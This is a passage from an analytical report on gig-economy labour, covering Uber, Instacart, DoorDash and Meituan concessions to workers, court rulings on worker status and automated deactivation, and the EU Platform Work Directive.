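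In April 2021, during the shortage, Uber made another change that drew less attention. It stopped automatically giving Californian drivers a share of higher fares. Uber had been taking 25% of the fare on its standard service, and now began taking whatever the passenger paid minus what the driver earned. In its example, a ten-mile trip in San Francisco had a fare of $19.10, and the driver got $14.33 under either system. If Uber could charge $25 for that trip without adding any surge pay, the driver would still get $14.33 under the new system, instead of the $18.75 she would have received under the old one. Uber would keep the remaining $10.67.

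Some Californian drivers had supported Proposition 22 because they valued their new freedom. The column *Uber reneges on the ‘flexibility’ it gave drivers to win their support* (Hiltzik, 2021) quotes one of them, who had driven in San Diego for five years and now felt "completely deceived". The measure still guaranteed drivers 120% of the local minimum wage for time spent on trips, plus 30 cents a mile. Uber could not withdraw that guarantee with an app update, because it was now law.

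The mismatch reading fits this case poorly, since Uber tightened controls while it was short of drivers. The erosion reading fits better, but Proposition 22 had also removed the legal risk of tighter control, and without it Uber might have kept the features and accepted the cancellations. The vote probably made it safe for Uber to withdraw the features, while the shortage made keeping them costly.

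### Tips at Instacart and DoorDash

Two American delivery companies had already given in to a different kind of pressure in 2019. Both had been using customers' tips to cover part of the pay they guaranteed workers.

Instacart, a grocery-delivery platform, began doing this in November 2018. It guaranteed at least $10 for certain jobs but could pay less of its own money if the customer tipped. Grocery Dive reported that Instacart paid 80 cents for one job on which the customer tipped $10. In January 2019, workers organised a campaign with Working Washington, a labour group. According to CNN (2019), 1,500 of them signed a petition stating that the change had cut their pay by an estimated 30% to 40%.

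Instacart reversed the rule on 6 February, about three months after introducing it. It separated tips from its own payments and promised back pay, Fortune (2019) reported. It also set a new minimum contribution of $7 to $10 for jobs that included both shopping and delivery, and $5 for delivery alone. The worker with the $10 tip would have received at least $17 for shopping and delivery. BuzzFeed News' *After Scrutiny, Instacart Will End Its Controversial Tipping Policy* quoted an email in which chief executive Apoorva Mehta apologised and wrote that "tips should always be separate from Instacart's contribution".

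DoorDash, which delivers restaurant meals, had a similar policy. If it promised a worker $10 for a delivery and the customer tipped $9, DoorDash paid only $1 itself (Fortune, 2019). It faced the same criticism as Instacart early in the year but was still defending the policy on 27 June, according to Quartz's *DoorDash CEO says company will change controversial tipping policy*. It gave in only after a series of tweets about the policy spread widely in July. By then the policy was two years old, according to *DoorDash Changes Tipping Practices After Public Backlash* (Abril, 2019). The new system began in August, and DoorDash increased its own contribution to each delivery.

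Workers helped publicize the rule, but customers made the publicity effective. People who had tipped to thank a courier learned that their tips had been saving the company money, and they could respond by tipping in cash or ordering elsewhere. The rule was also easy to explain in one sentence. When Uber drivers in California could no longer see a passenger's destination, their complaint was harder to publicize, and passengers had some reason to side with Uber.

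Neither company seems to have gone back to counting tips towards its guarantee. Doing so would be easy to notice and would revive the scandal. But the reversals restricted only one way of paying workers less. The companies can still lower their own payment per job, and an argument about base pay is much less likely to spread on Twitter. Workers also gained no say over the next pay formula.

DoorDash's delay also suggests that companies were not competing hard for couriers. If they had been, Instacart's reversal should have put pressure on DoorDash to follow, although delivering groceries is different work from delivering restaurant meals. DoorDash held out for more than five months, until its own reputation was at risk.

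### Late-delivery fines at Meituan

Meituan, China's largest food-delivery platform, took much longer to give up a control. It set a deadline for each order and fined riders who missed it.

In September 2020, the Chinese magazine *Renwu* described riders breaking traffic laws to avoid penalties, and the dangers this created. The article spread rapidly, and Meituan apologised within days. It promised riders an extra eight minutes per delivery and lower penalties in bad weather, according to Caixin Global's *Driven by algorithms food giants delivery riders win small reprieve* (2020). Meituan said the extra time would let riders wait for lifts and slow down at crossroads, as Zhang and Hu reported. Its rival Ele.me let customers decide whether to give the rider another five or ten minutes.

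These concessions gave riders more time but kept the fine for lateness. Riders could still lose income for being late in September 2021, when Meituan disclosed how it set delivery times, according to Caixin Global's *Meituan offers glimpse into how takeout delivery times are set* (2021). Two months later, a rider told Seow and Zhang (2021) that the time limit included the restaurant's cooking time, so he could lose pay for a delay he did not control. Meituan replied that it calculated each journey time in four ways, used the longest result and added a buffer, so riders may still have had the extra time.

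Meituan removed fines in stages. In 2022 it began ending them for dedicated riders, who work in organised teams, and introduced rewards for good service. By the end of 2024 the change covered all these riders in 80 cities, and Meituan promised to extend it to other riders within a year (TechNode, *Meituan addresses rider conditions with pledge to end delivery time penalties*, 2024). It made the promise during a regulatory crackdown on platforms' misuse of algorithms (Jiang, *Meituan to end late delivery penalty amid regulatory crackdown on algorithm misuse*, 2024). For crowdsourced riders, who take jobs more independently, Meituan began testing a points system in the city of Quanzhou in December 2024, and the system had reached 22 cities by August 2025 (Sixth Tone, *Never Too Late*, 2025).

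Reports differ on when Meituan finished abolishing fines. *美团推进算法治理优化* (云飞, 2026) dates the nationwide change to 2025, while *Delivery platform reforms prioritize riders' safety over speed* (Ji, 2026) dates the end of fines to early 2026. By November 2026, the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, the country's official union body, had announced that both Meituan and Taobao Flash Shopping, an Alibaba-owned rival, had fully abolished them.

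The companies replaced fines with points. Meituan riders who are repeatedly late and fall below the required score must take training or stop receiving orders for a time, according to City News Service's *Delivery Fines End at Meituan and Taobao, but Points Still Pressure Riders*. Taobao riders said that a low score brought them longer and less attractive trips. Taobao also pays a bonus to riders with high scores, so a late delivery can still cost them money indirectly. A Meituan rider interviewed in Guo and Wang's *Food delivery platforms to do away with financial penalties, sparking debate* (2025) expected a lower score to reduce her wages because the system would send her fewer orders.

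Points are still an improvement on fines for a rider who is usually on time. One late order no longer costs her part of the day's earnings, so she has less reason to run a red light to save two minutes. Points may be worse for someone who is often late, because a suspension stops them from working, while a fine only reduces their pay for a job. Muldoon and Raekstad would see little change in who has power, because Meituan still decides what counts as late and how to penalize it.

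In trials in some cities that ended fines, the rate of late orders rose by only about 0.8% and complaints fell by 12%, according to 中国宁波网's *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026). This Chinese news report does not explain who measured the figures or how. If the figures are right, Meituan gave up little by abandoning fines, either because fines had never done much to make riders punctual or because the new points system worked almost as well.

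Longer deadlines could help riders more than a different penalty. In July 2026, Meituan and the police in Suzhou began pausing the delivery clock while riders waited at red lights. Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026) describes how the app combines live traffic-light data with the rider's location. By November the pause was adding about 63 seconds to the average order that used it, according to IT之家's *美团“红灯停表”单均补时 63 秒登上热搜* (2026). By late August, red-light violations by riders in urban Suzhou had fallen by 27.5% and accidents by 12.4%, though the system had been running there for less than a month.

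Publicity started this process, but state pressure brought about much of the later change, first through the crackdown and then through the talks behind China's new agreements on platform algorithms. 赵 (2026), in *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商，覆盖2500万人*, a report in a Chinese business newspaper, explains that companies had reformed so unevenly on their own because whoever changed first stood to lose. A platform that gave riders more time risked losing customers to one with faster delivery. This is the competitive trap that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and a common rule can free platforms from it by making them all change together.

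The online retailer JD.com had entered food delivery and needed riders, which encouraged its rivals to treat theirs better, according to Dao Insights' *Why did Meituan go viral for ditching late delivery fines for riders*. Competition for customers favours tight deadlines, but companies that also compete for riders have a reason to relax them. That reason disappears if machines can make the deliveries.

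### How long the concessions lasted

The table sorts these cases by what seems to have been the main pressure, although most had more than one.

| Main pressure | Concession | When it began | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Bonuses and higher earnings for American drivers | Spring 2021 | Uber was cutting incentives by July 2021 |
| Legal threat | Drivers' own price multipliers in California | Early 2020 | Uber removed them in April 2021 |
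| Legal threat | Destinations shown before acceptance in California | January 2020 | Uber made this conditional in May 2021 |
| Publicity | Instacart stops counting tips towards pay | February 2019 | No sign of a return |
| Publicity | DoorDash stops counting tips towards pay | August 2019 | No sign of a return |
| Publicity | Meituan's extra eight minutes and lighter bad-weather penalties | September 2020 | Riders still faced fines in November 2021 |
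| State pressure and competition for riders | Meituan ends late-delivery fines | 2022 for the first riders, about 2026 for all | Still in force in late 2026, with points instead |

The concession that companies made because of a driver shortage was the shortest-lived, while some of those prompted by publicity lasted the longest. Legal pressure on Uber lasted as long as the company had a case to win, and might have achieved more if it had continued. It did continue in Spain, where the delivery company Glovo eventually agreed to employ its couriers.

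Seven concessions are too few to establish a pattern, and what each one cost the company could explain the differences between them nearly as well as what caused it. Uber withdrew price multipliers, saying that they were losing it trips. Ending fines seems to have cost Meituan very little, and the company has not brought them back. Both cases fit the erosion reading's prediction that rules survive when they cost companies little. The tipping reversals fit it less well, because both companies had to contribute more of their own money, at least at first.

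The temporary bonuses that Uber paid drivers in 2021 suggest that workers can have leverage without accumulating it. Drivers had stayed at home and Uber had lost business, so it paid them to return. They returned individually, and when pay fell again they had no organisation, contract or new right to use.

But a concession does not always show that workers had leverage. Uber gave Californian drivers control over prices because a court might classify them as employees, not because they were refusing to drive, so the leverage belonged to the state. Instacart and DoorDash made concessions because they were worried about their customers. In both cases workers benefited from someone else's ability to hurt the company, and would need such help again to win another concession.

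Meituan's case comes closest to showing concessions that accumulate. Over six years, an apology led to longer deadlines, then to the end of fines for some riders and later for all. Each step gave critics and officials a promise they could check. But riders had little formal control over this process, and the government could turn to other priorities, so it is much less clear that riders' own power grew.

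Losing these controls may also have helped convince some California drivers that they needed a contract. The San Diego driver who felt deceived in 2021 warned that "a storm is coming", and four years later the state's drivers won the right to bargain collectively. But the bargaining law passed partly because of Uber's insurance deal with lawmakers, so drivers' anger was at most part of the reason.

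## What courts have decided on worker status and automated deactivation

In many countries, a worker's legal status depends on who controls the work. People who run their own business take its risks and keep its profits, while people who work under someone else's direction get protections such as a minimum wage. Platforms put their drivers and couriers in the first group, arguing that nobody gave them orders or set their hours. Workers answered that the app directed them. They had good evidence, because an app that logs drivers off after three refusals follows a fixed rule and leaves a record, which makes its behavior easier to prove than a foreman's.

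Courts have used such evidence to decide worker status, the legal category that determines which labour rights apply. Other cases, under European data-protection law, concern whether software may suspend or remove a driver without a person making the decision. A worker who wins a status case gains rights because a company controls their work, while the data-protection cases challenge part of that control directly.

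### Why Uber's drivers won in Britain

British law has three categories of working people. Employees have the most rights, self-employed people have the fewest, and "workers" are in between, with the minimum wage, paid holiday and protection if they report wrongdoing. Two London Uber drivers, Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, claimed in a test case that they were workers. Uber replied that it was only their booking agent and that each driver had a contract directly with the passenger. Its app produced an invoice from the driver to the passenger, but the passenger never received it.

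An employment tribunal ruled for Uber drivers in October 2016, and the company lost three appeals, the last at the UK Supreme Court in *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021). The judges unanimously held that Uber's written contracts were the wrong starting point for deciding whether drivers were workers. They reasoned that employment law exists to protect people who have little say over their pay and conditions, and that it could not do so if companies could avoid it through the wording of their contracts. Any clause meant to stop drivers from claiming their rights was therefore void.

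The judges instead considered how much control Uber had over drivers, and emphasised five ways it exercised that control. Most importantly, Uber set the fare and its own cut, and a driver who charged less bore the whole discount. Uber also dictated the contract terms. Once drivers had logged on, it restricted their choice of trips by hiding the destination and penalising refusals. It controlled how they did the job by vetting their cars, giving drivers a route and removing those whose ratings stayed below 4.4. Finally, it stopped drivers and passengers from exchanging contact details, so drivers could not build up their own regular customers.

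The court treated ratings as a form of control because Uber used them only to manage drivers and decide whom to remove. On many websites, ratings help customers choose a seller, which gives sellers a commercial reason to please them, but Uber's passengers could not choose their driver. The court called Uber's use of ratings "a classic form of subordination".

Uber argued that it had to penalise drivers for refusing trips because refusals delayed passengers. The judges did not doubt that refusals caused delays, but said the question was whether the penalties made drivers subordinate to Uber. According to the gradual disempowerment argument, competition gives companies sound commercial reasons to take decisions away from people. The court accepted that Uber had such a reason, but still held that Uber owed drivers rights.

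Drivers' freedom to choose their hours did not help Uber's case either. A waiter who can turn down next week's shifts may still be an employee during the shifts he works. The court also upheld the tribunal's view that waiting for trips counts as work if the driver is in his licensed area. Suppose the minimum wage is £10 an hour, and a driver is available for ten hours but carries passengers for five. He would be guaranteed £50 under Uber's argument and £100 under the court's ruling.

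Uber objected that a driver waiting on its app could also be waiting on a rival's. According to Stevens & Bolton's *Landmark ruling for gig economy*, Uber offered no evidence of this, and the judges regarded the possibility as largely theoretical. A case with good records of drivers using two apps at once might therefore turn out differently.

The court did not forbid any of the controls it described. An employer can tell its staff which jobs to do and dismiss those who perform badly, provided it respects their rights. Drivers classed as workers gained a minimum wage and paid holiday, but no say over how the app set fares or assigned trips.

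### Why Deliveroo's riders lost

In November 2016 the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain asked Deliveroo to recognise it for collective bargaining on behalf of riders in Camden and Kentish Town, in north London. Deliveroo refused, so the union applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order an employer to bargain. The committee could do this only if the riders were "workers", which under the relevant law meant they had agreed to do the work personally.

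In May 2017, shortly before the committee heard the case, Deliveroo gave riders a new contract with a substitution clause, which let them send someone else to make a delivery without asking the company. The substitute did not have to be another Deliveroo rider, and a rider could hand over a job before or after accepting it. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that this right was broader than the one in the Uber case. Deliveroo also stopped requiring riders to wear its branding, according to another firm, Mills & Reeve.

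Wolters Kluwer's *Not Delivering*, a critical commentary on the case, identifies only two riders who had used substitutes among the 100 or so in the area, though Deliveroo put the number of riders at 216. One of the two regularly passed jobs on and kept 15–20% of the fee. The other had passed on one delivery after accepting it, and the union's lawyer doubted his account. The committee nevertheless decided that riders had a genuine right to send a substitute, so they had not agreed to work personally. It said Deliveroo was allowed to introduce the substitution clause even if it did so to defeat the union's claim.

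The union lost its final appeal at the UK Supreme Court in *Independent Workers Union of Great Britain v Central Arbitration Committee and another* (2023). The judges unanimously held that the riders did not have the kind of employment relationship that gives people trade-union rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. The riders' right to use substitutes was central to their reasoning, but the judges also relied on findings that Deliveroo did not end riders' contracts for refusing orders and did not object to them working for competitors.

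This ruling was narrower than the one on Uber. A lower court had let the union argue only that the committee's decision breached the riders' human rights, so the judges did not reconsider whether the riders were workers under the British law on union recognition. They added that even employees have no right to compulsory bargaining under the convention.

In both cases the judges said they looked at how the work operated in practice, but the contracts differed. Uber denied in its contract that it controlled drivers, while the way its app worked showed that it did. Deliveroo's new contract gave riders a right to send a substitute, which they could use in practice, though few did. But the judges in the Uber case had also discussed an earlier contract for Autoclenz workers, and considered its substitution clause void because the company had inserted it to avoid employment law. By that reasoning,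 the timing of Deliveroo's clause might have counted against it.

*Not Delivering* argues that the conduct of two riders was little evidence of the status of all the others. It compares the riders to university lecturers, who are still employees even though they often ask colleagues to cover a class. In March 2023 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that Deliveroo's riders in the Netherlands were employees, although their contracts had broad substitution clauses too. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the same court later required Deliveroo to apply the road-haulage industry's collective agreement to them.

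The British case shows why freedom in how to do a job is a poor substitute for a say in its terms. Deliveroo's contract let riders decide who would make a delivery, and that freedom helped to defeat their attempt to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. Uber similarly gave drivers in California more control while it was trying to prove that they were independent. Laws on worker status can therefore lead a company to loosen its controls, but the company may do so to avoid giving workers rights that would be worth more to them.

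### Employee status in New Zealand and the Netherlands

New Zealand's courts gave Uber drivers stronger rights than Britain's did. In *Rasier Operations BV and Others v E Tū Incorporated and Another* (2025), the Supreme Court of New Zealand held that four drivers were employees. The court looked for the "real nature" of the relationship (Buddle Findlay, *Supreme Court Upholds The Court Of Appeal's Decision*). The four drivers were employees whenever they were logged in to the app (Erickson and Burney, 2025, *What it means for Bay employers*). The five judges agreed on the result but not on all the reasons (IBFD, *Supreme Court Finds Uber Drivers Are Employees*).

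The case involved only four drivers, but thousands of current and former drivers could use the ruling to seek back pay and holiday pay, according to *Kiwi Uber drivers win employee status in Supreme Court decision* (Mitchell, 2025). The ruling may help future drivers less, because the Employment Relations Amendment Act 2026 has since come into force, according to an update from the law firm Jackson Russell (2025), and later cases will not necessarily follow the rules that the judges applied.

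A Dutch case on the status of Uber drivers has been less conclusive. A court in Amsterdam ruled that the drivers were employees, and Uber appealed. The appeal court asked the Dutch Supreme Court how much it should matter whether a driver behaves like an entrepreneur outside the job. In 2025 the Supreme Court replied that none of the relevant factors automatically outranks the others, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions. Strong evidence that an app controls drivers may therefore not be enough to establish that they are employees if they also run their own businesses.

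### The European limit on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, applies to drivers regardless of their employment status. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if that decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Closing a driver's account can do both, because it ends their contract and cuts off their income.

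The right has exceptions, such as when an automated decision is necessary for a contract. Even then, the company must at least let the person get human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Under Article 15 of the same law, people can also ask whether a company makes automated decisions about them and request meaningful information about the logic involved.

Drivers from Britain and Portugal brought cases in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. In March 2021 the district court decided two cases against Uber and one against Ola, a rival ride-hailing company. It ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

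Uber at first persuaded the judges that humans were meaningfully involved in closing accounts, according to the law firm De Clercq. It told them that software looked for possible fraud, a specialised team then investigated, and two members of the team had to agree before Uber closed an account.

In April 2021 the same court ordered Uber to reinstate another group of drivers, including five from Britain, and pay penalties of up to €150,000. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes the order as a finding that the dismissals breached Article 22. But ITPro's *Uber ordered to reinstate drivers fired by its algorithm* reports that Uber had not contested the case, and a default judgment is weak evidence of how Uber made its decisions. The appeals that followed in the March cases properly tested how Uber made those decisions.

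### What counts as human involvement

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the deactivation of four drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes how Uber's software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and how the risk team's protocols required staff to consider facts beyond what the software had found. But Uber did not say in its messages to three of the drivers what they had done wrong, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted them or let them give their side.

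The judges held that Uber had removed these three drivers by automated decision. Uber's review team worked in Kraków, Poland, according to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*. Uber had given the court no examples or figures for how often its staff spoke to a suspended driver before deciding whether to close the account. The London barristers' chambers Fountain Court quotes the court's conclusion that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act".

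The fourth driver lost this part of the case because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. The court considered that enough to make real human involvement plausible. It was not ruling on whether he had committed fraud.

A right to a human reviewer therefore doesn't guarantee a reviewer who can change the outcome. BDK Advokati comments that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. The driver also needs a real chance to speak before the company decides. Two employees who see only a fraud alert, and whose job is to confirm it, add little protection even if they follow the procedure carefully.

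Outcomes would be better evidence of genuine human review than procedures. Suppose software flags 1,000 drivers and reviewers close all 1,000 accounts. The software could be perfect, but the reviewers are more likely deferring to it. If they cleared 150 drivers after hearing from them, that would at least show that they can disagree with the software. A company that wanted to prove its reviews were genuine could publish how many drivers its reviewers cleared and how long each review took. The EU's newer Platform Work Directive adds requirements for human review.

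Even a reviewer with real authority applies the platform's rules, so review gives drivers no say in what counts as fraud or how low a rating can fall before deactivation.

In the linked cases, the Court of Appeal also treated assigning trips, setting prices, rating drivers and calculating fraud scores as automated decisions. Drivers had asked Uber about its batched matching and upfront prices, WageIndicator notes. They had asked Ola about its "fraud probability score" and the earnings profile it compiled for each driver. These rulings could help drivers partly understand everyday decisions about their work, as well as the decision to remove them.

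### Whether Uber complied

The appeal court ordered Uber to give the three drivers meaningful information about the automated decisions. Uber had argued that explaining its fraud checks would reveal trade secrets and help people evade the checks. This is a reasonable concern, since a driver who knows exactly what triggers an alert can stay just below the threshold. But the court held that it did not justify giving no explanation.

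In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had explained its decisions adequately to one of the three drivers but still not to the other two, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023). By then Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. The judge called the failure "serious", according to WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023). *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, published by the drivers' union ADCU, reports that the judge also questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to benefit its business.

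The penalty of €4,000 a day gave Uber only a weak incentive to comply. Refusing for a full year would cost about €1.5 million, which a company of Uber's size might pay to avoid revealing how its fraud checks work.

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automated deactivations. The French regulator, the CNIL, had received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020 and worked with the Dutch authority on the case. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and had permanently removed some for low ratings, with no human intervention. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

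Uber disputes the findings and is appealing. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and it never automated permanent deactivation. It considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes the fraud suspensions, so it does not show how many drivers the conduct affected. But Reuters notes that companies often get large fines reduced or overturned on appeal.

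### How far the decisions reached

Most of these cases took years and directly involved few people.

| Decision | People directly involved | Time taken | Immediate result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers' status, Britain | Two test claimants | More than four years from first ruling to last | Worker status, including while waiting for trips |
| Deliveroo riders' union, Britain | About 100 riders, or 216 by Deliveroo's count | Seven years from the union's request | No recognition |
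| Uber drivers' status, New Zealand | Four drivers | Three years from first ruling to last | Employee status |
| Uber deactivations, Amsterdam | Four drivers, of whom three won | Two years from first ruling to appeal | An order to explain, which Uber had not fully obeyed six months later |
| Dutch fine on Uber | More than 170 complainants | Six years from the complaint | €824.99 million fine, under appeal |

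The status rulings affect more workers than the claimants, because companies cannot easily deny other workers rights that a court has granted to people doing the same job. Uber had about 40,000 British drivers when the tribunal heard the case in 2016. But when Uber lost in 2021, it first responded that the judgment concerned "a small group of drivers" who had used the app in 2016, and that it had changed its business significantly since then. Other drivers might have had to bring their own claims to prove that the changes made no difference.

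Delay also gives companies time to change their contracts before a ruling. Deliveroo rewrote its contract after the union applied for recognition, and the committee judged the riders' status under the new terms. The Dutch fine covers Uber's conduct between 2018 and 2022. Drivers who could not work in those years needed an answer within days, and the fine does not compensate them. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action for compensation.

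Changes to the app itself are harder to attribute to the courts. Uber now says it uses human review and lets drivers dispute a suspension, which is roughly what the Amsterdam judges found missing. It may have improved its process because of these cases, or it may be describing much the same process it described in 2021. Only records of how often its reviewers overrule the software could show which is true.

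## What the EU Platform Work Directive requires and how far it has got

A law can cover every platform at once, unlike a court ruling against one company. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), set common rules in October 2024 for companies that use automated systems to organise paid work, including cleaning and translation as well as rides and deliveries.

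An EU directive sets out what national laws must achieve, and each member state writes its own law to match, a step called transposition. Until a state does this, workers there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to transpose the Platform Work Directive, and most missed the deadline.

### What a deactivated courier could do

Suppose a courier works under a self-employed contract in a country that has fully transposed the directive. On 1 March, software flags her for faking her location, and the platform closes her account.

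The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. It allows no exceptions to this, unlike the GDPR's limit on automated decisions.

The rule also covers much more than permanent removal. The directive's preamble defines a restriction as any limit on someone's ability to work through the account, including their access to jobs. Read literally, this would cover the ten-minute log-offs that Uber once imposed on British drivers who declined too many trips. A company could hardly have an employee approve each log-off, so it might have to stop using them. Courts may read the rule more narrowly, however.

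The directive is less clear about how carefully the person must consider the case. Staff who oversee the software must have the training and authority to override it, and the platform cannot punish them for doing so. But the rule on closing accounts requires only that "a human being" make the decision. An employee who approved every fraud alert within seconds might satisfy that wording, even though the Amsterdam appeal judges refused to count Uber's largely symbolic reviews as real human involvement.

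The platform must give the courier its reasons in writing by 1 March, the day her account closes. She can discuss them with a contact person and ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks of her request. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must reverse it or, if that is impossible, compensate her. The platform must correct a wrongful decision within two weeks of making it, which would be 15 March. But if she asks for a review on 8 March, the platform's answer is not due until 22 March, a week after the deadline for correcting the decision.

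She may not have these rights to reasons and a review, because they don't cover "business users". These are roughly people who sell goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary and have separate protections under a 2019 EU regulation. A platform that presents itself as only a booking agent, as Uber did in Britain, could argue that its couriers belong in this group. Even then, a person would have to make the decision to close her account.

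If she goes to court, a union or another group with a legitimate interest can support her, subject to national law. The court can order the platform to hand over evidence, including confidential information. That power could have helped the drivers in Amsterdam, where Uber argued that explaining its fraud checks would reveal trade secrets. Data-protection authorities can also fine platforms up to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

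The courier could use all these rights and still lose her account if a careful reviewer decides she broke the platform's rules. The directive gives her a better chance of getting a mistake corrected, but it leaves the platform to decide most of what counts as misconduct.

### Whether she is an employee

The directive requires each country to create a presumption of employment, a rule that treats a person as an employee when there are signs that the platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. A courier might show that the app sets her fees, tracks her route and penalises her for refusing orders. The platform would then have to prove that she is self-employed under national law. Judges must look mainly at how the work is done in practice, including what the software does, whatever her contract says.

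This helps her because the platform has most of the evidence. But the presumption does not automatically make anyone an employee, and in many cases the worker will have to start the process. *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive* (Zografidis, 2025) points out that workers hesitate to bring such claims because of the cost and the risk of losing their contract. Our courier has already lost hers, so she has less to fear than colleagues who are still working.

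Countries do not have to apply the presumption in tax or social-security cases, so a labour court could presume that a worker is an employee while the social-security office still treats her as self-employed. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that the presumption covers only work from 2 December 2026 onwards. A claim for holiday pay for earlier work would therefore depend on the old rules.

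As an employee, she would get whatever her country gives employees, such as a minimum wage and paid leave. She would also gain extra rights under the directive, which bars platforms from using software in a way that puts undue pressure on employees or endangers their health. That might help couriers challenge tight deadlines like those Meituan set in China.

The directive requires platforms to inform and consult employees' representatives before introducing or substantially changing monitoring or decision-making software. The representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. These rights are the directive's main contribution to collective voice, but they don't include a veto. A platform could consult a union about a new pay algorithm, listen to its objections and introduce the algorithm anyway. Muldoon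 and Raekstad would say that workers still lacked control.

If a platform successfully classifies all its couriers as self-employed, it has nobody to consult under this rule. The couriers' representatives can still request information about the software and act for them over their personal data. So the presumption of employment helps determine couriers' pay and holidays, and also whether they have a collective say over how an app manages them.

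### What platforms may do with workers' data

The directive's limits on data apply to everyone who works through a platform, employed or not. A platform must not use automated systems to process data about workers' emotions or private conversations, or collect data about them while they are off duty. It also must not use them to predict whether workers will join a union or take collective action, or to infer characteristics such as their health, religion or ethnic origin. These rules apply even if a worker consents because, according to the directive's preamble, people who depend on a platform often cannot freely refuse.

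Uber could still ask drivers for a selfie to check against the photo on their account, because the directive's ban on using biometric data covers only identifying someone by searching a database of many people.

Platforms must also tell workers the main factors their software uses, how much each one matters and how workers' own behaviour affects the results. If Uber paid drivers in Europe less because they had accepted low fares before, a suspicion that Kala tested, it would have to tell them. It would not necessarily have to stop, because a record of accepted fares is not on the list of banned data, and the directive sets no minimum rate or pay formula.

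Two less prominent rules could help workers organise. Platforms must give workers a way to contact each other and their representatives without the company monitoring the messages. They must also tell representatives and public authorities how many people work for them and, on request, workers' average hours and income. Researchers have so far had to work out drivers' earnings from volunteers' records, so official figures would be useful if governments published them.

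### How the presumption lost its common criteria

The directive began as a more demanding proposal about employment status. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2021) listed five signs that a platform controls its workers: it sets or caps their pay, supervises their work electronically, restricts their freedom over hours, tasks or substitutes, imposes rules on appearance or conduct, and limits their ability to find other clients. A platform that showed any two of these signs would count as an employer throughout the EU unless it proved otherwise.

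The European Parliament wanted to presume that everyone doing platform work was an employee. National governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, split one of the Commission's criteria into three and required three of the resulting seven to be met for the presumption to apply. The final directive has no list of criteria and refers instead to "direction and control" as each country's law defines them.

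The table applies each version to a courier whose app sets her pay and tracks her deliveries but otherwise leaves her free.

| Version | Test for the presumption | Result for this courier |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Two of five criteria | Presumed an employee |
| Parliament, 2023 | None | Presumed an employee |
| Council, 2023 | Three of seven criteria | Not presumed an employee |
| Final directive, 2024 | Direction and control under national law | Depends on the country |

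Negotiators reached an informal deal in December 2023, according to the European Commission, but that deal failed. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* reports that governments agreed on a text in March 2024, at the third attempt, and left the criteria largely to individual countries. Zografidis attributes the loss of an EU-wide presumption to these negotiations and to platform lobbying. He notes that every member state already used direction and control to identify employees, so the directive harmonises the procedure for proving employment but not the definition of employment.

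The Commission had also wanted the presumption to bind social-security bodies, and it had proposed giving platforms one week to answer a request for review, while the final directive gives them two. But the final directive is stricter about restricting or closing accounts, because it requires a person to make those decisions. In its 2021 summary, the Commission had promised human monitoring and review of important automated decisions.

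This pattern resembles the erosion reading's prediction that rules survive if they are cheap to follow and weaken if they are expensive. Having an employee decide each deactivation takes some staff time. Reclassifying workers would cost platforms far more, since the European Commission expected it to bring governments between €1.6 billion and €4 billion a year in extra contributions. Governments also wanted to preserve their own definitions of employment, which affect many workers outside the gig economy, and this could also explain the pattern.

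Leaving the definition to 27 countries also keeps some of the competition between them that a common rule could have removed. If one country makes the presumption easy to use and its neighbour makes it hard, platforms face higher costs in the first. Zografidis thinks a country could probably comply by listing a few signs of control, even if workers found the list unhelpful in practice. But Greek law presumed in some circumstances that platform workers were self-employed, and he considers that presumption incompatible with the directive.

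Countries can also go further than the directive requires. Poland published a draft law in August 2026 that would let its labour inspectorate reclassify workers, either at their request or after an inspection, according to The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026). Workers would not have to go to court, though they still could. The draft would also extend the presumption to the intermediaries that some platforms use to hire workers.

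### Where transposition stood at the deadline

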